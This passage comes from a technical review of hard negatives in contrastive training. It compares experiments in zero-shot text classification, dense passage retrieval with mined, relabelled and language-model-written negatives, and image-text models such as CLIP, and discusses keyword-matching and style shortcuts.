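- **Topic.** Options from the same article usually share a topic, so they discourage the model from choosing by topic alone. That could help with sentiment, because a good and a bad review of the same film have the same topic. Separate results for topic and sentiment would help to check this, but the graph shows only overall accuracy.
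- **Difficulty.** Random negatives may have become too easy early in training, as they did in Yang's experiment with slices of documents. Harder options of any kind would then have given the model more to learn from the same number of samples.

Liu and colleagues also tried using first sentences from the same product category as hard negatives for the reviews, and found no meaningful improvement. This fits the keyword explanation, since the dataset has only 29 broad categories and two reviews in the same category may share no keywords. It also suggests that a loosely shared topic is not enough to make a hard negative useful. But random negatives already worked well for the reviews, so there was less room to improve. Some of the hard negatives were also probably false negatives, since an opening such as "Excellent price" could belong to almost any favourable review.

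### Experiments that changed the word overlap

Miao, Cao and Tam (2020) came closer to testing the explanation in *Keyword-Attentive Deep Semantic Matching* by choosing negatives based on their keywords. Working at Tencent's WeChat, they trained the Chinese version of BERT on 60,000 pairs of questions, half of them matching, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing.

To find negatives, they ran each question through a search engine with its keywords added a second time for emphasis. They kept a candidate $Q$ for the question $q$ if it met both of these conditions:

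$$\frac{\mathrm{Sim}(q,Q)}{\mathrm{Sim}(q,q)} < 0.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{|q\cup Q|-|q\cap Q|}{|q\cap Q|} > 0.2$$

The first condition requires the candidate's search engine score to be less than 60% of the score the question gets when compared with itself. The second uses the ratio of keywords that only one question contains to keywords they share. If one question has the keywords "China" and "GDP" and the other has "China" and "housing prices", they share one keyword and differ on two, so the ratio is 2 and the pair passes. Both conditions remove candidates that are too similar and might be false negatives, while the word overlap comes from the search itself.

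Miao and colleagues also made negatives by swapping names, so that "What factors will affect China's GDP?" became a question about America's GDP. For the test, human annotators rewrote search results for 1,000 new questions, which produced 818 matching and 946 non-matching pairs. Because the pairs came from search results, many of the non-matching ones probably share keywords.

| Negatives in training | Accuracy on matching pairs | Accuracy on non-matching pairs | Passes through the data before training converged |
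|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 98.5% | 56.5% | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Keyword-overlapping and name-swapped | 96.2% | 91.6% | 2 to 3 |

With random negatives, the model wrongly accepted about 410 of the 946 non-matching pairs. With the new negatives it accepted about 80, but it rejected about 31 of the 818 matching pairs instead of 12. Overall accuracy rose from about 76% to 94%.

A keyword matcher would make the errors seen with random negatives, accepting pairs that share words but differ in meaning. The result is therefore better evidence for the keyword explanation than the accuracies from first-sentence prediction. It is weaker evidence about unseen tasks, because the test pairs and many of the training negatives came from the same kind of search. Miao and colleagues also didn't test word overlap and name swapping separately.

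Some of the improvement may also come from a stricter threshold. A model trained only on unrelated negatives can accept any pair that is more alike than two unrelated questions, even if it scores true matches higher. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to check how often matching pairs score above non-matching ones.

Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, varied the word overlap between queries and positives without changing the negatives. Their training task resembles first-sentence prediction. The query is a random sentence, the positive is the passage around it, and the negatives are the other passages in the batch. They varied how often they deleted the query sentence from its passage, then trained the model to answer questions and measured its accuracy.

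Deleting the sentence 90% of the time worked best. When Lee and colleagues never deleted it, the model could find the passage by looking for an exact copy of the query. Accuracy was then 6 points lower, about the same as that of a system using BM25, the keyword ranker. When they always deleted it, accuracy was almost 10 points below the best result, which they attribute to the model never learning that exact word matches are useful.

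The negatives came from the batch in every case, so easy negatives alone don't determine whether a model performs like a keyword ranker. The overlap between the query and the positive also matters. First-sentence prediction always removes the first sentence from the text, so the model can't match an exact copy, but names and topic words from that sentence often recur in the rest of the paragraph.

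### Zero-shot classification since 2023

No later study seems to have repeated the comparison of hard negatives in first-sentence prediction, and more recent work has concentrated on other methods. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) compared 38 models on 22 datasets, including several that Liu and colleagues used, but first-sentence prediction is not among its four main approaches. The best model was Qwen3-Reranker-8B, which scores how relevant a document is to a query. Its average F1 score was 0.72, while general-purpose language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters reached up to 0.67.

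The closest successor in design is *GLiClass* (Stepanov, Shtopko and colleagues, 2025), which also reads all the labels and the text in one input. For one part of the training data, the researchers had GPT-4o write 50 true and 50 false labels for each text, then varied how many of each they used with the same text. This part had only 2,000 texts, and they combined it with logic and entailment data in the final stage of training, so the model's overall scores don't show how much the false labels helped.

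*Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (2026) deals with similar labels at test time instead. A large language model first defines the labels and writes rules for telling easily confused pairs apart. For each text, a search step then selects the relevant rules, and a smaller model uses them to choose a label. The rules partly serve the same purpose as hard negatives, since they describe the differences between labels that a classifier might confuse.

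### What would test the keyword explanation directly

A direct test would train models on Wikipedia with a fixed number of wrong options and vary shared keywords separately from the source article. The table shows the results to expect if hard negatives help mainly because of keywords.

| Wrong options come from | Keywords shared with the text | Expected accuracy on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Other articles | Few | Lowest |
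| Other articles | Many | Close to the highest |
| The same article | Few | Close to the lowest |
| The same article | Many | Highest |

Small edits could produce the two missing combinations. Putting Berryman's name into a sentence about another politician would give a negative from a different article that shares a keyword. Replacing "Berryman" with "he" in the existing hard negative would give a negative from the same article without the name. If the hard negative helped equally with and without the name, the name could not be the reason it helped.

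Researchers could also change the positives, as Lee and colleagues did. If they removed the shared keywords from each positive and used only random negatives, keyword matching would no longer work in training. If the keyword explanation is right, accuracy on unseen tasks should then rise without hard negatives, unless the edits removed too much of the meaning.

The tests would need to measure keyword matching as well as overall accuracy. One way is to split the test questions by whether the shortcut gives the right answer, as Štefánik and colleagues did. For instance, a business story about a sports sponsor might contain the word "sports" several times but never the word "business". A model that relies on keywords should do much worse on such stories than on business stories that use the word "business", and training with keyword-sharing negatives should narrow that gap.

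## Document search: finding and writing negatives that share the query's words

Unlike a text classifier, which chooses among a few labels, a search engine chooses among millions of passages, nearly all of them wrong. Training can include only a small sample of those passages, so developers have to decide which wrong ones to use.

Embedding-based search engines process queries and passages separately. They compute the passage embeddings in advance, then look for the ones closest to each new query's embedding, so a passage can match a query without sharing its words. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) gives the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" One passage with the answer describes Sala Baker's role as "the villain Sauron". A keyword search would have difficulty finding this passage, and an embedding model can find it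 only if it has learned more than keyword matching.

### Passages from keyword search

Karpukhin and colleagues took their hard negatives from BM25, the keyword ranker. For each question, they chose a highly ranked passage that matched most of the question's words but did not contain the answer. They trained a BERT-based model with different kinds of negatives on Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. The table shows how often the answer appeared in the model's top 5, 20 or 100 passages.

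| Negatives | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 random passages | 47.0% | 64.3% | 77.8% |
| 7 passages from BM25 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 74.8% |
| 7 from the batch | 51.1% | 69.1% | 80.8% |
| 31 from the batch | 52.1% | 70.8% | 82.1% |
| 127 from the batch | 55.8% | 73.0% | 83.1% |
| 31 from the batch, plus 1 BM25 passage per question | 65.0% | 77.3% | 84.4% |
| 31 from the batch, plus 2 BM25 passages per question | 64.5% | 76.4% | 84.0% |
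| 127 from the batch, plus 1 BM25 passage per question | 65.8% | 78.0% | 84.9% |

When each question already had 31 negatives from the batch, adding one BM25 passage per question raised top-5 accuracy by 12.9 points, and adding a second brought no further gain. The BM25 passages of the other questions in the batch also served as negatives, bringing the total for each question to 63. The larger number can't explain the improvement, because 127 ordinary negatives gave a top-5 accuracy of only 55.8%.

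Top-100 accuracy rose by only 2.3 points. Random negatives were apparently enough to get the right passage into the top 100, and the BM25 passages mainly helped the model rank the top candidates. Many of those candidates probably share words with the query, so the pattern fits the keyword explanation, although Karpukhin and colleagues measured only accuracy.

BM25 passages worked less well on their own. Seven BM25 passages gave better top-5 accuracy than seven random passages, but worse top-100 accuracy. The two-feature model may show why. Training it only on a wrong passage with more keywords than the right one made its keyword weight negative, and it began to rank the ferry timetable above the dog-training passage.

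Trained only on Natural Questions, the model also outperformed BM25 on two other datasets, with a top-20 accuracy of 69.9% versus 55.0% on WebQuestions and 86.3% versus 70.9% on CuratedTREC. Karpukhin and colleagues did not repeat their comparison of negatives on these datasets, so it is unclear how much the BM25 negatives contributed.

On SQuAD, another question-answering dataset, BM25 beat the embedding model by 68.8% to 63.2%. SQuAD's annotators wrote the questions while looking at the passages, so the questions reuse the passages' words. Keyword matching works well on such data, and training against it may bring little benefit.

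Lu, Hernández Ábrego and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Passage Retrieval with Improved Negative Contrast*, compared several kinds of hard negative on both datasets. Every model also used negatives from the batch. The table shows how often the top-ranked passage contained the answer.

| Hard negatives added | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 30.1% |
| Nearest passages by a coarse embedding of 25 numbers | 42.4% | 33.7% |
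| Nearest passages by a finer embedding of 512 numbers | 42.1% | 33.4% |
| BM25 passages | 50.0% | 30.7% |
| Other passages from the same article | 51.0% | 30.6% |
| A mixture | 50.3% | 33.4% |

BM25 negatives added 9.5 points on Natural Questions but only 0.6 on SQuAD, as expected if keyword matching usually finds the right passage on SQuAD. Negatives from the same article as the right passage had almost the same effect as BM25 negatives on both datasets. But Lu and colleagues put the article's title in front of every passage, so these negatives also shared the title's words with the right passage. This comparison, like the first-sentence prediction experiment, therefore can't separate the effect of a shared article from that of shared words.

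### The model's own mistakes

BM25 passages are hard negatives for a model that relies on keywords. As the model improves, it rejects most of them easily, and they no longer represent its mistakes. Developers can then use the model itself to find new ones. *Boosted Dense Retriever* (2021) describes the usual procedure:

1. Train a search model on an initial set of negatives.
2. Run the training queries through it and keep the highly ranked passages without a "relevant" label as new negatives.
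3. Discard the model and train another from scratch on the new negatives.
4. Repeat until performance stops improving.

Xiong and colleagues' version, ANCE, updates the negatives while the model trains. Every update to the model changes its embeddings, so finding its current mistakes requires recomputing the embeddings of the whole collection. Karpukhin and colleagues needed about 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors to do this once for 21 million Wikipedia passages. ANCE therefore trains the model in one process while another embeds the collection with a recent copy of the model, so the negatives are always slightly out of date. In the comparison in *Optimizing Dense Retrieval Model Training with Hard Negatives* (2021), ANCE refreshed its negatives every 10,000 training steps.

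ANCE reached a top-20 accuracy of 81.9% on Natural Questions, compared with 78.4% for the model of Karpukhin and colleagues. ANCE started from their trained model, so some of the 3.5-point gain may come from additional training.

Self-mining can work against any shortcut because it selects the wrong passages that the model ranks highly, regardless of why it ranks them highly. It is limited mainly by the collection, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*. If no passage contains a particular kind of error, such as a reversed relation between two people, mining can't supply one.

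### Negatives from a language model

A language model can write hard negatives that a collection lacks. For the DIVER search system, Sun and colleagues gave a language model each query with a relevant passage and asked for a hard negative of at least 300 Chinese characters. They warned in the prompt that too much word overlap would make the task "too simple".

Their example of a negative for the query "How to grow roses" is a text about rose-coloured lipstick. It is a counterexample to keyword matching, but a model can reject it by topic alone. Advice on arranging cut roses would be harder to reject, because it shares the word "roses" and much of the query's topic. The DIVER prompt permits such a text but doesn't require it.

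Sun and colleagues trained on about 200,000 examples, mostly from medicine and mathematics, and added 20,000 written hard negatives. Their first model had an nDCG@10 score of 28.9 on BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, compared with 24.4 for ReasonIR-8B, an earlier model for the same purpose. nDCG@10 is higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results. Sun and colleagues report no results for a model trained without the written negatives, so it is unknown how much those negatives contributed to the score.

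Keyword matching still helped the finished system. With expanded queries, the model alone scored 33.9, and averaging its scores with BM25's raised that to 37.2. The same combination raised ReasonIR-8B from 32.6 to 35.7. The embeddings therefore lacked some of the information that keyword search provides. Robinson and colleagues' image experiments suggest that hard negatives could contribute to such a loss, but neither result tests this.

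### Literal matches in newer models

Several tests since 2025 have examined whether search models still favour passages that repeat the query's words. Fayyaz and colleagues made use of people and places that have more than one name. For example, they asked when "Seyhun" was born and compared two versions of a passage with his birth date, one calling him "Seyhun" and the other "Houshang Seyhoun". Across 250 such pairs, all six models tested scored the version with the query's exact name significantly higher. This preference does no harm when both passages contain the answer, but it can rank a wrong passage with the exact name above a right one with a variant.

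In another test, both passages named the subject of the query in their first sentence, but only one gave the answer. Contriever, trained on unlabelled text with only in-batch negatives, tended to score the passage without the answer higher. Dragon+ and a related model were the best at scoring the right passage higher. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute Contriever's result to its training method. But the stronger models were also trained on labelled search queries, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives.

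Training with hard negatives did not prevent failure on the harder test with the Assassin's Creed passages. Contriever chose the passage with the answer in 0.4% of cases and Dragon+ in 1.2%. Even the best of the eight models, ReasonIR-8B, chose it in only 8.0% of cases, and its training data included hard negatives from a language model. These errors also affect systems that answer questions from search results. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when it received the passage with the answer, but did about as badly with the misleading passage as with none.

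Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested two newer and larger embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B. Each test item has three sentences: an original $a$, a paraphrase $p$, and a distractor $d$ that reuses most of the original's words but changes its meaning. If $D$ is the distance between two embeddings, the model succeeds when

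$$D(a,p) < \min\{D(a,d),\, D(p,d)\}$$

On CounterFact, where the distractor changes a name or another entity, both models were nearly perfect. SugarCrepe++, a set of image captions, includes subtler changes. On these captions, the models did best when the main object changed, but struggled when only a colour, a size or the relation between two things differed. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that this kind of training leads models to use the easiest difference available, which is often an entity.

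Current embedding models thus seem to have overcome the crudest form of keyword matching, but they can still miss a change of meaning when two texts share most of their words. The available negatives may be part of the reason, since two passages from a real collection usually differ in many ways at once, and a model can tell them apart without noticing who did what to whom. The captions are short statements, so the result may not fully apply to queries and passages.

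### Right answers among the mined negatives

Mining often selects false negatives, which are right answers that nobody labelled. The number selected grows as the model improves, because a better model ranks more of them near the top. To avoid them, Karpukhin and colleagues discarded passages that contained the answer text. This works reasonably well for names and dates but misses passages that give the answer in different words.

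The damage from false negatives can outweigh the benefit of hard negatives. In *RocketQA* (2020), a model trained with negatives from the batch scored 32.39 on MS MARCO, and adding mined hard negatives without filtering them lowered the score to 26.03. *RocketQA* dealt with the false negatives by using a cross-encoder, a slower model that reads the query and passage together.

In *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025), Thakur and colleagues corrected the labels. GPT-4o-mini checked the hard negatives for each training query, and if it found a possible right answer among them, the more expensive GPT-4o rechecked the query. About 3% of the queries in SciDocsRR, a dataset of scientific papers, had at least one false negative. For MS MARCO, the paper reports 56%, but the counts in its table give 67%.

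Many MS MARCO queries are so vague that several passages answer them. For instance, the query "name meaning yin and yang" has one labelled answer, but other passages explain the words equally well. When GPT-4o found more than seven false negatives for a query, Thakur and colleagues dropped it as too ambiguous.

They tried three ways of correcting the remaining data: deleting every training example that contained a false negative, deleting only the false negatives, and relabelling the false negatives as positives. The table shows nDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100 for two models, E5 with 110 million parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7.6 billion. BEIR is a collection of search benchmarks, and AIR-Bench uses questions written by language models about subjects such as law and finance.

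| Model and training data | BEIR, all 16 datasets | BEIR, 7 unseen datasets | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5, original labels | 50.8 | 42.5 | 36.8 |
| E5, affected examples deleted | 50.6 | 42.3 | 36.4 |
| E5, false negatives deleted | 51.1 | 43.1 | 37.4 |
| E5, false negatives relabelled | 51.5 | 44.5 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5, original labels | 50.4 | 44.1 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5, false negatives deleted | 50.2 | 43.3 | 34.8 |
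| Qwen2.5, false negatives relabelled | 51.8 | 45.4 | 36.5 |

Relabelling raised the BEIR average by 0.7 points for E5 and 1.4 for Qwen2.5. On the seven BEIR datasets that were new to the models, the gains were 2.0 and 1.3 points. On AIR-Bench, all of which was new to the models, they were 1.8 and 1.7. Correcting labels therefore generally helped on unseen subjects, but E5's score on Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about the climate, fell from 39.1 to 36.7.

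Deleting the false negatives helped E5 a little and Qwen2.5 not at all, even though training no longer penalised right answers. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from the additional positives. The average MS MARCO query originally had only 1.1 positives, and the new ones give the model examples of other ways to answer the same query. Some may work as hard positives, since they can word the answer differently from the passage the assessor marked.

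Relabelling also introduces errors. Three people judged 670 of the pairs, and their agreement with the models had a kappa of 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for GPT-4o-mini, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For the question "Which is a food magazine, Latin Mass Magazine or Saveur?", GPT-4o accepted a passage about the magazine *Food & Wine*. The passage shares the question's topic and the words "food" and "magazine", but it describes neither of the two magazines. Training on it as a positive would reward the kind of match that a hard negative should discourage.

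Weaker judges appear to make more such mistakes. In *ARHN* (2026), which uses open models to correct the labels, Qwen3-8B changed an average of 3.1 negatives per query to positives and removed another 3.9. The larger Qwen3-32B changed 1.6 and removed 2.2. The smaller model probably relabeled only partly relevant passages as positives and removed useful hard negatives, which can make the training data worse.

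### Recognising generated negatives by their style

A language model can write deliberately wrong passages, which should avoid most false negatives, but training on them can fail for another reason. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 10,000 queries from each of four datasets, changing only the negatives. The table shows nDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Negatives per query | MS MARCO in Chinese | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
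|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 random | 66.48 | 54.49 | 76.70 | 53.56 |
| 15 mined with BM25 | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| Up to 15 generated | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 15 mined and 3 generated | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |

Training on generated negatives alone gave scores near zero on three of the four datasets, far below those with random negatives. This is probably because the positive was then the only passage in the comparison from the real collection, so the model could find it by recognising the style of machine-written text, without using the query. In the test, every passage came from the collection, so this shortcut couldn't help the model rank them.

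Zhang and colleagues' loss includes only each query's own positive and negatives. If it had also included the positives of other queries in the batch, the model would have had to choose among several real passages and could not have identified the right one by style alone. Their experiments did not test this.

Adding three generated negatives to 15 mined ones helped slightly on MS MARCO but hurt on the other three datasets. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the mixture did worse than random negatives. Mined negatives alone beat random ones by only 1.84 points on average, and they did slightly worse on recall, the share of relevant passages found in the top ten. For this model, mined negatives improved the order of the results more than the number of relevant passages found.

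The content of the generated passages was part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues grouped all the passages by the similarity of their embeddings, and about 24% of the generated negatives fell into groups that contained only generated negatives. General background made up 88.8% of these isolated negatives, compared with 63.8% of those grouped with real passages. The negatives grouped with real passages were more likely to be specific and to name the wrong person, thing or date.

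Improving the content of the generated negatives would not remove the stylistic clue. To see how the model learned to use it, Zhang and colleagues saved copies of the model during training and measured how it treated the two kinds of negative. The gradient weight in the table is again the probability that the model assigns to a negative. The alignment compares the gradient from the generated negatives with the gradient from the positive, and −1 means they point in exactly opposite directions.

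| Phase | Checkpoint | Gradient weight, generated relative to mined | Alignment with the positive's gradient | Gradient size, generated relative to mined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 1.34 | – | – |
| Early | 10 | 1.10 | −0.73 | 0.91 |
| Transition | 20 | 1.28 | −0.65 | 1.02 |
| Transition | 30 | 0.25 | −0.53 | 1.22 |
| Late | 50 | 0.08 | −0.42 | 1.32 |
| Late | 80 | 0.0046 | −0.24 | 1.42 |

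In the early phase, the generated negatives were at least as hard as the mined ones because they resembled the queries even more closely. During the transition, the model learned to recognize them by superficial signs, and their weight began to fall sharply. In the late phase, a generated negative carried 8% of the weight of a mined one at checkpoint 50 and less than 0.5% at checkpoint 80, so almost all the useful training came from the mined passages.

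This doesn't fully explain the result, because if the generated negatives had simply stopped mattering, the mixture should have done about as well as mined negatives alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra damage to what they call gradient drift. Training raises the positive's score and lowers the negatives' scores. When a negative closely resembles the positive, the two gradients are nearly opposite, because the same features affect both scores. The alignment weakened from −0.73 to −0.24, while the gradient from generated negatives grew relative to that from mined ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model was still changing substantially, but was learning to recognise a passage's source instead of its relevance.

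The evidence for drift is weaker than the evidence for the collapse. A negative's gradient is its weight multiplied by how strongly its score responds to changes in the model. At checkpoint 80, a generated negative's score would need to respond about 300 times as strongly as a mined one's for its gradient to be larger, which seems unlikely. The figures would make more sense if the researchers measured the gradients before applying the weights, but then the late drift would barely affect the model. In a second measurement of the same kind of mixture, the weight had already collapsed by checkpoint 10, and at checkpoint 100 the gradient from generated negatives was only 0.58 times the gradient from mined ones. Most of the damage may instead have happened early, while the model was learning to use style.

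Sun and colleagues may have partly avoided this problem in DIVER by having a language model write some of the positives as well, so that a machine-written style is no longer a sign that a passage is wrong. But their prompt for positives asked for a web page with a title and 400 to 800 words, while the one for negatives asked for a passage of at least 300 Chinese characters. Unless they evened out these differences, the model being trained could still have used length and layout to tell positives from negatives.

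### A repair for generated negatives

Zhang and colleagues propose CausalNeg, which changes both how a language model writes the negatives and how the search model trains on them. The writing step is based on the idea that a relevant passage must meet several requirements at once. If $\phi_k(d)$ is 1 when passage $d$ meets requirement $k$ and 0 otherwise, the passage is relevant only when all $K$ values are 1. A good hard negative fails exactly one requirement.

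The language model first lists the reasons the known positive answers the query. It then plans a way to break each important requirement. If the query is about what an enzyme does, the new passage could discuss a related enzyme, or describe the right enzyme's structure instead of its function. If the query is about events in 2019, the passage could cover 2017. Finally, the model writes the passage, preferably by rewriting a mined negative and keeping its style, including its flaws.

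These passages blended in much better. Only 3% fell into groups of their own, down from 24%, and their average similarity to the query was 0.516, close to the 0.529 of mined negatives. But training on them alone still gave scores of almost zero on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, so better writing did not remove the shortcut.

The change to training adds a second term to the contrastive loss:

$$L = L_{\text{contrastive}} + \lambda\left[-H_{\text{gen}} + \left(P_{\text{gen}} - \frac{N_{\text{gen}}}{N_{\text{gen}} + N_{\text{mined}}}\right)^2\right]$$

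The method converts the similarities of all the negatives to the query into probabilities that add up to 1. $P_{\text{gen}}$ is the total probability of the generated negatives, and $N_{\text{gen}}$ and $N_{\text{mined}}$ are the numbers of each kind. With three generated and 15 mined negatives, the squared term is smallest when the generated ones have a sixth of the probability, the same as their share of the 18 negatives. This counteracts the collapse because it penalizes the model for pushing all the generated negatives far below the mined ones. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the whole addition.

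$H_{\text{gen}}$ is the entropy of the probabilities within the generated group, a measure of how evenly they are spread. It is highest when all the probabilities are equal, which happens when a query's generated negatives are all equally similar to it. Zhang and colleagues instead claim that maximising $H_{\text{gen}}$ scatters these negatives across the range of similarities, so that their source can no longer be inferred from a score. The formula does not encourage this scattering, so the squared term is the more likely reason for any benefit, but Zhang and colleagues did not test the two terms separately.

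CausalNeg scored highest on all four datasets, averaging 66.55, compared with 64.65 for mined negatives alone and 63.05 for the simple mixture.

| Training on TriviaQA | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| 15 mined negatives | 56.75 |
| With 3 ordinary generated negatives | 53.16 |
| With 3 ordinary generated negatives and the added loss | 57.11 |
| With 3 requirement-based negatives | 57.61 |
| With 3 requirement-based negatives and the added loss | 59.02 |

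Either change reversed the drop in score caused by ordinary generated negatives, and using both scored 2.27 points higher than using mined negatives alone. Increasing the number of requirement-based negatives from three to ten per query raised the score to 60.65.

Negatives that break a single requirement resemble the small changes to attributes and relations that misled the models in Rizwan and colleagues' test. Such negatives might therefore correct a weakness that mined passages do not, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure reliance on keywords. They also used only one small search model, and negatives written by a different language model might contain different clues to their source. All four test sets came from the same datasets as the training queries, so it is unknown whether the repair helps on unseen tasks.

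## How many hard negatives to use, and what to mix them with

A developer can increase the influence of hard negatives by adding more of them, replacing random negatives with them, or giving each one more weight in the loss. In first-sentence prediction, accuracy on unseen tasks generally rose up to the highest setting of nine. In entity linking, the share of hard negatives hardly mattered once it reached a quarter. Other experiments found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate setting, but some of them tested models only on data like the training data, and the best setting for such data may not be the best for unseen tasks.

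### The hardest 5% and the hardest 0.1%

Cai, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?*, removed some negatives during training according to their difficulty. They used MoCo v2, which trains an image model without labels, on photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The query and the positive are two altered copies of the same photograph, and the negatives are altered copies of random photographs. At each training step, the researchers ranked the negatives by their similarity to the query and kept only those in part of the ranking. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's representations and measured its accuracy on ImageNet.

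| Negatives kept | Accuracy compared with keeping all of them |
|---|---|
| Hardest 5% | 0.7 points lower |
| Next hardest 5% | 15 points lower |
| Third hardest 5% | 47 points lower |
| Easiest 95% together | About 5 points lower |

Cai and colleagues conclude that the hardest 5% of negatives are both necessary and sufficient for full accuracy. They are necessary only for about the last 5 points of accuracy, because the easiest 95% were enough to reach the rest.

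At a temperature of 0.07, removing the hardest 0.1% of negatives raised accuracy from 64.8% to 66.3%. Most of these were false negatives, meaning they belonged to the same class as the query. Removing only the false negatives raised accuracy to 66.4%. Accuracy fell to 63.7% when only the negatives from other classes were removed, so extremely hard negatives could still be useful if they were labeled correctly. At the default temperature of 0.2, which spreads the push away from the query more evenly across negatives, removing the hardest 0.1% added only 0.2 points.

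The 0.1% figure probably reflects the dataset. With 1,000 classes of similar size, about one random photograph in 1,000 shares the query's class. With ten equal classes, it would be one in ten, and the harmful part of the ranking could be much larger. The models were also trained and tested on the same collection, so the results don't show which negatives help on unseen tasks.

### Synthetic negatives for image-text models

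The steepest fall comes from a study of CLIP, a method that trains an image encoder and a text encoder to give matching pictures and captions similar embeddings. CLIP's negatives are normally the other captions and pictures in the batch. In *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) added harder negatives by doing arithmetic on the embeddings, which avoids creating new captions or pictures.

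For each picture, they took the 256 wrong captions in the batch with the most similar embeddings, then made new vectors from them in six ways:

1. Blend a hard caption with the picture.
2. Move a hard caption further away from the picture.
3. Mix two hard captions in random proportions.
4. Add random noise to a hard caption.
5. Move a hard caption a small step in the direction that most increases its similarity to the picture.
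6. Do the same using only the sign of each number in that direction.

They did the same for each caption, using the hardest wrong pictures. The models trained on about 1.7 million captioned pictures from the web. In the zero-shot test, the model chose the ImageNet class name that best matched each photograph.

| Synthetic negatives | Temperature | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Learned | 10.4% |
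| None | Fixed at 0.07 | 10.1% |
| All six methods, combining pictures and captions | Learned | 7.6% |
| All six methods, with the right caption in place of the picture | Learned | 8.7% |
| Mixing and noise only | Learned | 10.0% |
| Mixing and noise only | Fixed at 0.07 | 11.0% |

The study identifies two ways synthetic negatives fail, one of which comes from combining picture and caption embeddings. CLIP puts the two kinds in separate regions with a gap between them, so a combination can land where no real caption does. When the researchers moved caption embeddings away from the picture's, 87.8% of the results were easier than 90% of the real hard negatives. Blending caption embeddings with the picture's made vectors that were too close to the picture, and therefore to its correct caption.

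The other failure is positive leakage. The researchers replaced the picture in the formulas with its right caption to keep the new vectors among the captions. Up to half of a blend could then come from the right caption, but the loss still treated the blend as wrong, making it close to a false negative. These blends had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 to the right caption, compared with 0.19 for a random caption. Mixing two wrong captions gave 0.23 and adding noise gave 0.19, so neither method had much leakage.

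SNAP, Giakoumoglou and colleagues' method, uses only mixing and noise. It also fixes the temperature, which CLIP normally adjusts during training. After the researchers switched on the synthetic negatives, the adjustable temperature fell to its minimum allowed value, 0.01, within half a pass through the data. At 0.01, a negative whose cosine similarity is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, so training pushes almost entirely against the few hardest negatives. At 0.07, it gets only about 4 times the weight. Fixing the temperature made ordinary CLIP slightly worse, so it helped only in combination with the synthetic negatives.

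The researchers then varied the number of synthetic negatives. ImageNet-V2 is a second set of test photographs for the same classes.

| Synthetic captions per picture | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.4% | 8.4% |
| 32 | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| 64 | 11.0% | 9.6% |
| 128 | 10.7% | 8.9% |
| 256 | 9.1% | 7.0% |
| 512 | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| 1,024 | 3.1% | 2.0% |

Using too many hard negatives lowered accuracy far more than using the right number raised it. On ImageNet, the best setting was 0.6 points above ordinary CLIP, while the highest setting was 7.3 points below it. With a coarser image encoder, the average gain over three runs was only 0.18 points, and two of the runs gained less than 0.1. SNAP also helped on most other test sets. The coarser model's accuracy at identifying types of aircraft, for instance, rose from 1.9% to 3.4%.

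Giakoumoglou and colleagues say the collapse happens because the task becomes too difficult. But even 1,024 synthetic captions are only a fifth of the wrong captions for each picture, so repetition may also play a part. The synthetic captions all derive from the same 256 captions, and half are noisy copies, an average of two for each original. If one of the 256 describes the picture correctly, its copies repeat the error of treating it as wrong.

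More emphasis on hard captions explains only part of the gain. With the temperature fixed, repeating real hard captions gave 10.4% and weighting them more heavily gave 10.5%, while repeating random captions gave 10.0%. The new vectors therefore added something the existing captions did not.

### Changing the weight

Changing the weight of hard negatives can be a gentler control than changing their number. *H²EM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses compositional zero-shot learning, in which a model has to recognise new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model trained on pictures of sliced apples and peeled oranges might have to label a picture of a sliced orange. The hard negatives are labels that share either the state or the object with the right one, such as "sliced apple" for the sliced orange. The loss multiplies the exponential of each hard negative's score by a weight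 $w$, and $w = 1$ gives the ordinary loss.

| Weight | Accuracy on seen combinations | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.1% | 53.8% |
| 3 | 52.4% | 54.1% |
| 5 | 51.9% | 54.0% |
| 7 | 51.9% | 53.7% |
| 10 | 51.7% | 53.6% |

Li and colleagues attribute the decline to too much focus on the hardest negatives. The decline is small, if it is real. Accuracy on unseen combinations fell by 0.5 points between weights of 3 and 10, and the reported error over five runs was 0.2. The gain from 1 to 3 could easily be chance. Accuracy on seen and unseen combinations peaked at the same weight, so this experiment gives no sign of a trade-off between them.

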